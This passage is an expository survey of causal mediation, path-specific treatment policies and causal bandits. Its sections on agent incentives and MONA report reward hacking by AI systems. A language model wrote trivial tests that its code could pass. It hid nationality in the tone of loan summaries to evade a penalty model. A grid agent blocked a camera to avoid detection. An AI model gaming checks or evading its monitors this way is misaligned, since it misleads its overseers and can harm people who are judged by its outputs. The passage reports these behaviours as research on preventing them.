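Within each difference, only the person's own confidence changes, and only along the chosen path. The difference is zero if that path carries no effect for anyone, whatever values the other paths carry. The twin effect has the right sign if the path works in the same direction for everyone. Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, had also avoided the recanting witness by changing what passes along chosen arrows, using a fresh copy of the noise.

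Twin effects still differ from natural ones. Recall the two models of the workshops that no experiment can tell apart. In the first, the workshops cost a third of people their confidence, and in the second, they cost nobody theirs. Suppose now that mental health is good only for people who are both confident and employed. The effects are then:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, A → Z → Y | 2/3 | 1/3 |
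| Twin, A → Z → Y | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Natural, A → Z → M → Y | −1/3 | 0 |
| Twin, A → Z → M → Y | 1/9 | 1/9 |

The twin effects are the same in both models, as they must be if data can identify them. But in the first model, the twin effect through employment has the opposite sign to the natural effect through employment.

Le and colleagues studied such differences in July 2026. They proved that the twin and natural effects are equal if the outcome is linear in Z and M with no interaction between them. For log-linear outcomes, the same holds for effects expressed as ratios. They also derived limits on the size of the difference:

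- For yes-or-no outcomes, they give an upper limit for each path that researchers can calculate from data.
- The natural effects along the two paths have an identified sum, and so do the twin effects. If these sums differ by some amount, the differences on the two paths must total at least that much. A gap of zero is no guarantee of agreement, though. In the table, both sums are 1/3 in both models.

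Their results on sign and ranking come from simulations, not proofs. They tested four set-ups with a continuous mediator, each with 320 combinations of values for four parameters. The two kinds of effect ranked the four paths differently in 37.5% to 59.7% of combinations, depending on the set-up. (The abstract gives a range of 15% to 56%, which excludes the highest of these figures.) The two kinds of effect had opposite signs in 8.1% to 27.5% of combinations for A → Z → Y and in 18.4% to 36.7% for A → Z → M → Y.

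Le and colleagues didn't base the parameters on any real application, so these percentages don't measure how often twin effects mislead in practice. More importantly, disagreements over ranking became more common as the correlation between Z(0) and Z(1) grew more negative, which no data can reveal. The twin effects and a fifth term add up to the total effect. The fifth term is zero when Z is not a common cause of M and Y that the treatment affects, but its size did not predict disagreement. Twin effects are thus better suited to testing whether a path carries any effect than to deciding which path matters most.

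### The case for nested counterfactuals

Defenders of natural effects argue that the alternatives change the question. Someone who asks whether homework explains the programme's success wants to know whether the programme changed students' homework and whether that change affected the same students' results. The natural indirect effect is the average of these changes in results. Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect*, call it the most fundamental of the three measures because it meets the sharp null criterion without assumptions, even when data cannot identify it.

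This kind of question sometimes arises in law too. Robins and colleagues cite a 1996 US court ruling, which Pearl has used as an example, that the central issue in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". Pearl holds that a causal question can make sense even if no one could carry out the intervention. Chen and Lin quote his slogan, "Causation without manipulation? You bet!"

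Chen and Lin also show that separable effects can fail the sharp null criterion if the only assumptions made are ones a trial can check. A four-group trial could show that the other substances in cigarettes leave the distribution of blood pressure unchanged, but not that they leave each person's blood pressure unchanged, because increases in some people might offset decreases in others. The separable indirect effect might then be nonzero even if blood pressure mediated nothing for anyone. Ruling this out requires an assumption about individuals, which is as untestable as cross-world independence.

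This is a good objection to treating separable effects as proof of a mechanism, but it doesn't affect their practical use. Someone deciding whether to promote nicotine-free cigarettes needs to know how many heart attacks they would prevent, and the separable effect measures that whether or not blood pressure is the reason.

Nabi and Benkeser describe a case where a nested counterfactual involves only one world. Let A be a programme to chlorinate a community's water, M the presence of *E. coli* at a household's tap, and Y illness. Let S be the presence of a contamination source upstream. Suppose that without chlorination, *E. coli* reaches the tap in every household with such a source, and that households without one never have it. Then S = M(0), and Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome of chlorinating the water while setting M by the decision rule M = S. Researchers who measure S can use their data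 to refute these conditions if they are false. Nabi and Benkeser don't claim that such a variable is available in most applications.

### When the answers agree

If cross-world independence holds along with the other assumptions of the mediation formula, the natural and interventional effects are equal. The separable effects also equal them if the treatment has suitable components. An analyst can then report one number for all three questions.

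Miles proved that the natural and interventional indirect effects can also agree without cross-world independence. They agree if, among people with the same M(0), changing the mediator has the same average effect on the outcome with and without the treatment. Both then equal the total effect minus the controlled direct effect, at every value of the mediator. The result holds even if the treatment affects a measured common cause of M and Y. Wright's linear models without interactions satisfy this condition, but in general it can't be tested, because nobody knows M(0) for people who got the treatment.

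Full mediation is another example, since the mediator's effect then can't depend on the treatment. If M and Y have no hidden common cause within either treatment group, the interventional indirect effect equals the total effect, as the natural one does.

When the answers differ, the right one depends on what someone plans to do. In the river-blindness example, a health service that opens clinics and lets people continue buying the drug themselves should expect 65% of people to keep good sight. If it opens clinics and gives the drug to half the population by lottery, it should expect 55%.

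## Policies that optimise only some causal paths, 2017–2026

The policies described so far maximise the outcome, whichever causal paths the benefit takes. Sometimes the objective should instead be a path-specific effect, which counts only the benefit that arrives by certain paths. A doctor may want to know which drug works best chemically, leaving aside how willing patients are to take it. The designer of an article recommender may want it to earn clicks by finding articles people like, but not by changing their tastes.

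### Choosing a drug for its chemical effect

In 2017, Miles and others studied adherence to HIV drugs in Nigeria. In *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways*, Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018) then asked which drug each patient should get if the choice of drug didn't affect adherence.

Let W be a patient's records, A the drug, M adherence and Y the outcome, and let A = 0 be a reference drug that is easy to take. The aim is to find the decision rule f that maximises

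E[Y(f(W), M(0))].

Each patient gets the drug that the rule picks, but takes it as reliably as they would have taken the reference drug. If W accounts for every common cause of A, M and Y, the noise terms are independent and the data have enough overlap, this equals

Σ E[Y | A = f(w), m, w] P(m | A = 0, w) P(w),

summed over w and m. It is the mediation formula with a decision rule in place of A = 1. The condition for identifying it is the same as for a fixed treatment, the absence of a recanting district, because all the rule does is pick a treatment for each w.

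An invented example shows how the best choice can change. Suppose that a strong drug works for 90% of the patients who take it as prescribed and the reference drug for 60%, while either works for 20% of the patients who skip doses. Only 40% take the strong drug as prescribed, against 80% for the reference drug. The success rates are:

- reference drug: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52
- strong drug: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48
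- strong drug with the reference drug's adherence: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

A policy that maximises the overall outcome prescribes the reference drug, and one that maximises the chemical effect prescribes the strong drug. A clinic that switched everyone to the strong drug would lower its success rate from 52% to 48%. To get the 76%, it would also need to keep adherence up, for example by treating the side effects.

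The method extends to cases where doctors review a patient's treatment several times. At each stage, the factors for adherence use the reference drug, and the factors for health use the drug the rule picks. The method can still be used when a hidden common cause, such as general health, affects the health measurements at every stage, as long as it does not directly affect adherence or the doctors' choices.

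### Estimates from Nigeria

Nabi and colleagues tried four ways of learning the best rule from data:

- **G-formula.** Fit a model for each factor in the formula, then work out the best choice at the last decision, the best choice at the one before it, and so on.
- **Q-learning.** Model the expected outcome of each choice directly, again starting from the last decision. Each record gets a weight, P(m | reference drug) / P(m | drug taken), so that adherence in the weighted data looks as it would under the reference drug. In the invented example, a patient who took the strong drug as prescribed would count 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 times, and one who didn't would count 0.2 / 0.6 = ⅓ times.
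- **Value search.** Estimate the outcome of every rule in a simple family and pick the best. The estimate is reliable in large samples if any two of three models (for treatment, mediator and outcome) are correct.
- **G-estimation.** Model how the direct effect of the drug varies with the patient's records. For path-specific policies, this worked only for a single decision.

The data covered more than 50,000 patients who were new to treatment. The outcome was the logarithm of the CD4 count, a measure of immune cells in the blood, where higher is better. Nabi and colleagues held two mediators at their reference levels, adherence and the drugs' toxicity. The estimated average outcomes, with 95% intervals, were:

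| Method | Decisions | Path-specific policy | Overall policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-formula | 2 | 6.89 (5.76 to 7.10) | 6.79 (5.68 to 6.90) |
| Q-learning | 2 | 7.34 (6.10 to 7.55) | 6.89 (5.82 to 7.12) |
| Value search | 1 | 5.58 (5.54 to 5.62) | 5.56 (5.55 to 5.58) |
| G-estimation | 1 | 5.62 (5.50 to 5.67) | 5.79 (5.59 to 6.04) |

Under the treatments that patients actually received, the average was 5.64 for the two-decision problem and 5.54 for the other. Nabi and colleagues conclude that policies aimed at the direct effect lead to better outcomes than policies aimed at the overall effect. The table supports this only weakly, since the path-specific policy did better with three of the four methods but the intervals overlapped each time. When they held only adherence at its reference level and let toxicity vary, the path-specific policy did better only with Q-learning.

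The two columns also describe different situations. The path-specific figures assume reference levels of adherence and toxicity, which a clinic can't bring about by prescribing a drug. Similarly, the 76% in the invented example isn't the result the clinic would get by changing only its prescriptions. Some of the figures are also hard to believe. Converted back from natural logarithms, 5.64 is a CD4 count of about 280 and 7.34 is about 1,540, which is above the normal range of 500 to 1,500.

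The choice of objective changed the rules themselves. In the value search, the best CD4 count for switching between two groups of drugs was 550 for the path-specific policy and 250 for the overall one. The objective may also change which observations are useful. When Nabi and colleagues approximated the G-formula policies with decision trees, only the tree for the overall policy used the patient's adherence in the first six months. Their explanation is that much of the variation in adherence comes from the drugs, and holding adherence at its reference level removes that part.

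### Rules for individual patients with several mediators

In *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes*, Dolmatov, Moodie and colleagues (2026) extended this work to treatments with several mediators. They use interventional effects, which are defined by drawing the mediators at random and so avoid cross-world assumptions. Their rules can also subtract a cost that depends on the mediators, such as the expense of treating a side effect.

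To leave out the paths through one mediator, M₁, they hold M₁ at its distribution under the reference treatment. This requires the extra assumption that, among patients with the same records, the effect along the other paths does not depend on the value M₁ would have under the reference treatment. They describe this as a strong condition that suits data where M₁ is only weakly associated with the other mediators. The assumption probably fits HIV drugs poorly, since toxicity is one reason patients skip doses.

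Dolmatov and colleagues offer two estimators. One specifies how treatment and mediators affect the outcome but leaves the influence of the patient's other characteristics flexible. The other makes no such assumption and approximates the distribution of the mediators by a limited number of points. In simulations where the models were correct by design, with 500 data sets of 1,000 patients each, both estimators produced rules nearly as good as the best possible one, including when the objective was path-specific.

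Dolmatov and colleagues used the overall effect in their real application, which covered 311,474 kidney transplants. The decision was whether a patient should get a kidney from a donor with hepatitis C, and the mediator was rejection of the kidney. The effect through rejection was negligible next to the direct effect. For 31% of patients, the 95% interval for the total effect on survival included zero, although only 3.63% had received such a kidney. Dolmatov and colleagues infer that more patients could have had these kidneys without any loss of overall survival. But an interval that includes zero may also include a serious harm, so the inference needs closer study.

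### Incentives to control and to respond

The same mathematics can help predict what an AI system will learn to do when trained to maximise an objective. Everitt and colleagues define two kinds of incentive for a system that makes one decision.

An instrumental control incentive concerns variables that the decision can affect. Take a recommender that chooses posts to maximise clicks, where the posts also influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks. Suppose the system follows an optimal policy, but the user's opinions develop as they would have under some other choice of posts. The system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions if this would change the expected number of clicks, whichever optimal policy it follows. The change in clicks is a natural indirect effect through opinions.

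A graph allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a causal path from the decision through X to the objective. If the decision changes X but X does not affect the objective, there is no such incentive, even if every optimal policy changes X in the same way.

A response incentive concerns variables that can affect the decision. X has one if every optimal policy responds to X, meaning that in some circumstances a different value of X would lead to a different decision. The test has two steps:

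1. Delete the arrow into the decision from each observation that the one-decision test allows it to ignore.
2. Check whether a causal path from X to the decision remains.

In the earlier example of the university that predicts applicants' grades, the first step removes the arrow from gender, so there is no response incentive on gender. But the graph allows one on race, through the applicant's high school, and hiding the school would remove that incentive.

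Whether a response incentive is desirable depends on the variable. A university wouldn't want its predictor to respond to race, but the developers of an AI system want it to respond when someone presses its off switch.

Both tests show only what a graph allows, not whether the incentive exists in a particular case or how strong it is.

### Leaving a path out of the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the recommender's incentive to influence opinions. Their method is for what they call delicate variables, which are hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. To reward the recommender for desirable opinions and penalise undesirable ones, someone would have to list them, and few people would want to.

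Let Z be the delicate variable. To choose an action, the agent does the following:

1. It takes a default action ā and a policy for its own later actions as given.
2. It predicts how Z would develop after the default action.
3. For each available action a, it calculates the expected total reward if Z developed as in step 2 and everything else responded to a.
4. It takes the action with the highest total.

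At the next decision, it observes the actual state and repeats the process.

The quantity in step 3 is E[U(a, Z(ā))], where U is the total reward. It equals the direct effect on the reward of choosing a rather than ā, plus a constant. Z no longer depends on the action, so the graph in which the agent optimises has no causal path from the action through Z to the reward, and therefore no instrumental control incentive on Z.

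Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways of predicting Z in step 2. The most principled is to simulate a policy that the designers trust. The simpler alternatives are to use a rule for how Z usually changes, or to assume that Z stays as it is. The prediction must not depend on the action being considered, because that would restore the incentive. Everitt and colleagues had proposed an example of the third approach, a recommender rewarded for the clicks predicted by a fixed model of the user's original tastes.

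### The person on the short path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. There is a long way round and a short path along a river, but a person is standing on the short path. The rewards are:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1, and the task ends | 1, and the task ends |
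| Take the short path | Nothing happens | 10, and the task ends |
| Push the person | 0, and the person falls into the river | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short path and earns 10. A path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and assumes that it won't change. It therefore calculates that the person would still block the short path after a push, so it takes the long way and earns 1. To check that this is the better behaviour, Farquhar and colleagues also scored both agents with a penalty of 11 for pushing, which neither agent knew about. The ordinary agent scored −1 and the path-specific agent scored 1.

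They also tested a clumsy version of the path-specific agent, which took a random action 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident. At its next decision the person's current position was the river, so it took the short path. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty. (Nothing in the rewards covers helping the person out.)

The path-specific agent therefore gains nothing by changing the person's position, but it can still gain by observing the position and acting on it. Suppose the agent must commit to one of the two routes, though it may push first, and the person is already in the river one time in ten. The ordinary agent gains nothing by seeing where the person is, since pushing and then taking the short path earns 10 either way. If the path-specific agent can't see the person, both routes have an expected reward of 1. If it can, it takes the short path when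 the person is in the river and the long way otherwise, for an average of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, which is 0.9 more than without seeing the person.

The method cuts the graph's arrow from the action to the position and leaves the arrow from the position to the reward. Hiding the position from the agent would do the opposite of what the designers want, because an ordinary agent could still push blindly and earn 10, while a path-specific agent could no longer adapt to it.

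### What the designers have to supply

A system can still influence something it has no incentive to influence. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users become more interested in the topics they see. They treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, since earning loyalty through good recommendations seems fair. With all three ways of predicting preferences, users' preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, and accuracy was about the same. They still drifted, even when the recommendations were random, because every article shown changes someone's preferences a little.

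The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm. Political views may be fairly stable, since people hear arguments from many sides. But a recommender with no incentive to radicalise users could still do so if the articles they find most interesting also happen to be radicalising. Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove stability.

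The designers must also supply the causal graph, decide which variables are delicate and choose a baseline for each. A delicate variable may be hard to measure if it is a belief, and deciding which influences on people are acceptable is an ethical question.

When a task has more than one step, experiments generally can't identify the objective. The first action changes other parts of the state, which are recanting witnesses because they affect later rewards both directly and through the delicate variable Z. Designers who have a simulator can avoid this problem by rerunning it with the same random numbers and a different action. Otherwise, they have to approximate the objective. A poor approximation may lead to bad choices, but it doesn't restore the incentive to change Z as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action.

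### Rewarding one step at a time

A more drastic approach is to leave out every later state, so that nobody has to decide which ones are delicate. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, usually to maximise its total reward over a whole task. This can teach it to use early steps to set up a later reward that its developers never meant to give. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that prevents this kind of learning. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two methods reward an action at step i as follows:

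- ordinary reinforcement learning: rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T
- MONA: rᵢ + approvalᵢ

Here r is the reward at each step, T is the last step, and the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to.

Their theorem follows from the test for control incentives. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, causal paths run from an action through every later state to later rewards, so the system has a control incentive on all those states and rewards. Under MONA, it has a control incentive only on the immediate state, reward and approval.

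They tested the method in three settings, two of which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024. In those two, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards from the second step counted towards the first.

In the first setting, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that did sort the list. It received less training reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

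In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the highest possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

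The model with ordinary training scored more than this and almost never received a penalty. It had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant had the less favoured nationality, so the tone of the summary became a mediator between nationality and decision. The model's score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in the application. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

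The third setting was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Each box in the hole earned a reward of 1, but the task ended once the camera detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. MONA also stopped this behaviour in an agent that had started out blocking the camera every time.

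The approval must not depend on actual outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the approval was the reward for that decision. The model being trained soon went back to hinting at nationality, because this approval restored the path from the summary through the decision to the reward.

MONA can't prevent cheating within one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A system may also learn to mislead the overseer, since it still has an incentive to control the approval. The theorem covers only incentives, so an action could still set up a later exploit by chance.

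Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval predicts future rewards perfectly, but real overseers will fail to approve of some good actions. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it.

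## Which variable to intervene on, 2018–2026

The decisions described so far were about how to set a given variable. In practice, the decision-maker often has to choose the variable too. A school that wants better exam results could change who enrols in a programme, how much homework students do or how many hours of supervised study they get. A causal graph can rule out some of these options before anyone tries them.

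Researchers usually treat the choice of which variable to intervene on as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. Someone repeatedly picks one of several options, sees the reward and tries to earn as much as possible. Their regret is how much less they earn than if they had picked the best option every time. Trying options that could never be the best adds to the regret, so it helps to discard them at the start.

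### Sets that may be worth setting

In *Structural Causal Bandits*, Lee and Bareinboim (2018) define an option as any set of variables fixed at constant values. Fixing no variables is also an option. The decision-maker knows the graph but not the functions or the noise. With five yes-or-no variables there are 3⁵ = 243 options, since the decision-maker can leave each variable alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1.

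Intervening on different sets of variables can give the same expected outcome. In the chain Z → X → Y, setting X cuts the arrow from Z, so setting both variables gives the same expected outcome as setting X alone. Lee and Bareinboim call a set minimal if no smaller subset gives the same expected outcome in every model with that graph. A set is minimal exactly when each variable in it has a causal path to Y that avoids the others. In the chain, the minimal sets are {Z}, {X} and the empty set.

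A minimal set is possibly optimal if, in some model with the given graph, setting its variables to their best values gives a better outcome than any other minimal set can. The remaining minimal sets are distinct options, but in every such model another minimal set does at least as well.

If Y shares no hidden common cause with any of its ancestors (the variables with a causal path to Y), the only possibly optimal set of variables to intervene on is all of Y's parents. Any other intervention leaves the parents with some distribution of values, and the expected outcome is an average over that distribution, so setting the parents to their best combination does at least as well.

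### When to leave a variable alone

A hidden common cause can make it better not to set a parent of Y. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example that one can picture as a clinic. Half the patients have condition 0 and half have condition 1. The physicians can tell which, but the managers can't, so the condition is a hidden variable, U. Treatment 1 cures condition 0, and treatment 0 cures condition 1. Under protocol 1, physicians give each patient the treatment that works for them, and under protocol 0 they give the other one. At present, they follow each protocol half the time. With Z for the protocol and X for the treatment,

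X = Z ⊕ U and Y = X ⊕ U,

where ⊕ again gives 0 if the two values are equal and 1 if they differ.

If the managers impose protocol 1, every patient recovers. If they impose a treatment, only half recover, because each treatment is wrong for half the patients and imposing one prevents physicians from using what they know about each patient. Setting both variables is no better, since the protocol has no effect once the treatment is fixed. Managers who always set both will therefore never exceed a recovery rate of ½, however much data they collect.

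Now keep the graph but let Y be a health score equal to X + U, so that treatment 1 adds a point for every patient. The expected outcomes in the two cases are:

| The managers set | Y = X ⊕ U | Y = X + U |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
| The protocol | 1 | 1 |
| The treatment | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The graph alone therefore doesn't determine whether to set the protocol or the treatment. It does show that setting the better protocol works at least as well as leaving the clinic alone. The protocol shares no hidden common cause with recovery, so the result without intervention is an average of the results under the two protocols.

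In other graphs, doing nothing can be best. Suppose Z is a test result that reveals the condition, with Z = 1 ⊕ U, and physicians prescribe whatever treatment the result indicates, so X = Z. Everybody recovers if the managers leave the clinic alone, whereas fixing either the result or the treatment at one value for everyone would cure only half.

Lee and Bareinboim's general test starts by removing every variable that has no causal path to Y. It then builds a group of variables around Y:

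1. Start with Y.
2. Add every variable in the same district as a member of the group, meaning that double-headed arrows connect them.
3. Add every variable that a member of the group affects. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The group's border is the set of all variables outside the group that are parents of its members. A set is possibly optimal if and only if it equals the border after all arrows into the set are cut.

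In the clinic with two protocols, the group consists of recovery and treatment (X), and its border is the protocol (Z). Cutting the arrows into the treatment, including the one from the hidden condition, leaves only recovery in the group, and the treatment becomes the border. The possibly optimal sets are therefore {Z} and {X}.

Lee and Bareinboim tried the method on simulated problems. In one graph with five yes-or-no variables to choose from, only three of the 32 possible sets pass the test. The results after 10,000 rounds with a standard bandit algorithm, averaged over 300 runs, were:

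| Options considered | Number of options | Regret | Runs choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly optimal sets | 16 | 91.4 | 99% |
| Minimal sets | 75 | 472.4 | 97% |
| All sets | 243 | 1,469.0 | 85% |
| All five variables together | 32 | 2,784.8 | 0% |

The functions were chosen so that setting all five variables would fail, so the last row shows that this can happen, but not how often. The saving in the first row is more general, because the test never discards the best option.

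Some variables, such as a patient's age, cannot be set. In *Structural Causal Bandits with Non-manipulable Variables*, Lee and Bareinboim (2018) extend the approach to these cases. They remove such variables from the graph, keep the connections that ran through them, and apply the same test. If age affects both treatment and recovery, removing it leaves a double-headed arrow between the two. Letting physicians choose the treatment may then work better than any fixed treatment, even though the original graph had no hidden common cause.

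### One variable, set by a rule

The managers' problem would disappear if they could see each patient's condition and set the treatment by a decision rule. Simoes, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits*, allow such rules but let the decision-maker set only one variable. In one example, a doctor wants to improve a patient's kidney function over three weeks. Because of side effects, the doctor can prescribe medication in only one week, to change the patient's weight, blood pressure or renal blood flow.

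They make three assumptions:

- There are no hidden common causes.
- A rule for X may use all of X's ancestors, and nothing that X affects.
- If W is an ancestor of X, a rule for X may also use whatever a rule for W could use.

Someone who could set several variables would simply set all of Y's parents. With only one, the choice is harder.

### Why a full mediator is at least as good

Suppose X lies on every causal path from W to Y, so that X fully mediates W's effect. Then some rule for X does at least as well as any rule for W. The proof by Simoes and colleagues copies what the rule for W would have done:

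1. Take any rule for W. The decision-maker can see everything that it uses, and so can work out the value w that it would choose.
2. Find the value x that X would have taken if someone had set W to w.
3. Set X to x. Since W affects Y only through X, Y is the same as it would have been under the rule for W.

Suppose a school programme raises exam scores only by getting students to do more homework. The school might enrol only the students who had low marks last year. It could get the same scores by controlling homework directly, giving those students the amount they would have done in the programme and everyone else the amount they would have done outside it.

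Step 2 has a gap that the formal proof doesn't cover. The value x can depend on unobserved noise, so the school can't know exactly how much homework a given student would have done. The result still holds. The school can instead draw the amount at random from the distribution for similar students. Without hidden common causes, the unpredictable part of a student's homework is unrelated to anything else that affects the score, so the average score stays the same. That average is again no higher than what the school would get by picking the best amount for each kind of student.

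This repair fails if there is a hidden common cause. Suppose that motivated students do more homework and also learn more from each hour of it. The programme then adds homework mostly for the students who benefit most from it, which a random draw would not do, so enrolling students could be better than setting their homework.

The same failure occurs in the clinic example. The treatment fully mediates the effect of the protocol, yet the managers do better by setting the protocol because they can't see the condition. Simoes and colleagues use the same functions to make this point. If the managers could see the condition, they could match the treatment to it and cure every patient, so the treatment would be as good a choice as the protocol. A constant treatment would still cure only half the patients.

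Conversely, if some causal path from W to Y avoids X, then in some model all of the influence on Y runs along that path, and setting W gives a better outcome than setting X. So for any W that affects Y, setting X is at least as good as setting W in every model if and only if X fully mediates W's effect.

If the decision-maker sees every variable earlier than X, the rule for X can also ignore the value of W, by the earlier result on causal paths. The rule for X may still need the observations that a rule for W would have used. For example, if last year's marks reflect ability that also affects this year's score, the best amount of homework may depend on those marks.

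### An outcome with one parent

If Y has a single parent, A, every causal path to Y goes through A, so no other variable is better to intervene on. The decision-maker doesn't need any observations, for the same reason as in the chain Z → X → Y, so the best policy is to set A to one constant.

This comparison leaves out costs. Setting A may be far more expensive than setting an earlier variable, and the earlier variable could then be the better choice.

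### When an earlier variable is worth setting

When an outcome has two parents, a common ancestor of both may be the best variable to intervene on. Suppose students pass only if they attend lessons and do their homework, and a part-time job stops them from doing either. Enforcing only one of these requirements leaves the other unmet, whereas getting students to give up the job fixes both. If attendance made little difference, enforcing homework might be the better choice, so all three variables are candidates. Family income is not a candidate if it affects only whether students take a job, because the job then fully mediates its effect on passing.

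Simoes and colleagues prove that exactly two kinds of variable are worth trying:

- parents of Y
- variables with causal paths to two different parents of Y, where the two paths meet only at their start

These variables make up the minimal set. For each one, there is a model in which it is a better choice than every other variable in the set, so leaving it out could mean missing the best choice.

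Menger's theorem, a standard result about paths in graphs, gives a simpler description of the minimal set. By the theorem, a variable has two paths to Y that share only their endpoints exactly when no single variable in between lies on every path. The minimal set therefore consists of the ancestors of Y whose effect on Y has no full mediator.

### Finding the candidates

One could compare every pair of paths, but large graphs have far too many. The algorithm by Simoes and colleagues, called C4, looks at each variable and arrow only once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. It works backwards from Y and gives each ancestor a label, which they call its connector:

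1. Each parent of Y is its own connector.
2. For any other ancestor, collect the connectors of its children, leaving out children that don't affect Y.
3. If they are all the same, the variable takes that connector. If there are at least two different ones, the variable becomes its own connector.

The minimal set consists of the variables that are their own connectors. As an example, take a graph with these arrows:

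- H → G → F → D → B → Y
- F → C → Y
- H → C

The algorithm handles each variable after its children:

| Variable | Connectors of its children | Its own connector |
|---|---|---|
| B | (parent of Y) | B |
| C | (parent of Y) | C |
| D | B | B |
| F | B and C | F |
| G | F | F |
| H | F and C | H |

The candidates are B, C, F and H. The algorithm drops D because D affects Y only through B, and G because G affects Y only through F. It keeps H because H can affect C without going through F. If C responds to H but not to F, only H can change both parents of Y.

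In the kidney example, four candidates remain: the patient's weight at the start, after one week and after two weeks, and renal blood flow after two weeks. With that graph, the doctor never needs to consider blood pressure.

### How much the search shrinks

Simoes and colleagues ran the algorithm on random graphs, 1,000 for each combination of size and density, with the variable that had the most ancestors as Y. In graphs with 500 variables, the share of Y's ancestors that remained as candidates was, on average:

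| Expected number of arrows per variable | Share kept |
|---|---|
| 2 | 17% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 8 | 62% |
| 11 | 77% |

Dense graphs have more paths that bypass any one mediator. The share kept also depends on the size of the graph. With 5 arrows per variable, it was 70% in graphs with 20 variables, compared with the 29% in the table.

Graphs of real systems tend to be sparse. They also tested graphs from a public collection of models and a graph of train delays in the Netherlands, all with fewer than 4 arrows per variable on average. In some of the largest graphs, the algorithm removed more than 90% of the candidates. They excluded outcomes with only one parent, and including them would have made the method look even better.

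They also ran a bandit algorithm on four of the public graphs with and without the reduced list, 300 or 500 times each. Regret was lower with the reduced list on all four. Regret here measures only the choice of variable, not the choice of its value.

Learning which value to choose was computationally harder than choosing the variable. The bandit algorithm learned separately for every combination of values that X's ancestors could take. For the largest of the four graphs, this needed more memory than a laptop had, so the job ran on a server with 350 gigabytes allocated to it. The method reduces the number of variables to try but not the number of observations each rule uses. Choosing the variables and the observations together is a separate problem.

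The method also depends on having the right graph. An unnecessary arrow can only add candidates, but a missing arrow may remove the best one. If several graphs are plausible, one can run the algorithm on each and try every variable on any of the resulting lists.

### Several objectives

A treatment may have to be both effective and safe. In *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits*, Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu (2026) study problems with several outcomes. Like Lee and Bareinboim, they let the decision-maker set any number of variables to constants, and they allow hidden common causes. Often no single option is best on every outcome. An option is Pareto-optimal if no alternative does at least as well on every outcome and better on at least one.

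Tossing a coin can now help, although it can't with a single objective. In an example by Elahi and colleagues, the expected outcomes are:

| | Y₁ | Y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Set X = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set X = 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Leave X alone | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Setting X = 0 a third of the time and X = 1 otherwise gives an average of ⅓ on each outcome. This is better on both outcomes than leaving X alone, although neither setting is by itself. Elahi and colleagues' learning algorithm compares each option with such mixtures. In 50 simulated runs of 25,000 rounds, it always discarded the option of leaving X alone, after about 12,900 rounds on average. An otherwise identical algorithm that compared options only in pairs never discarded it and had nearly twice the regret.

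Randomising may also be the only way to get the best result while meeting a requirement. If one option gives Y₁ = 1 and Y₂ = 0, and another gives Y₁ = 0 and Y₂ = 1, a decision-maker who wants the highest average Y₁ with an average Y₂ of at least ½ should choose each option half the time.

Having several outcomes also changes which sets of variables are worth intervening on. In 2025, Shriya Bhatija and colleagues extended Lee and Bareinboim's test by building one group around all the outcomes. Elahi and colleagues show that this keeps sets that are never needed. In one of their counterexamples, X₁ and Y₁ have a hidden common cause, and X₁ also affects X₃, which affects only Y₂. The group around both outcomes includes X₃, so the test keeps the option of intervening on nothing. This option is never needed, because setting X₃ to its best value does at least as well for Y₂ and doesn't affect Y₁.

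Their corrected test considers each outcome's hidden common causes separately. In the simplest case, where no outcome affects another, it works as follows:

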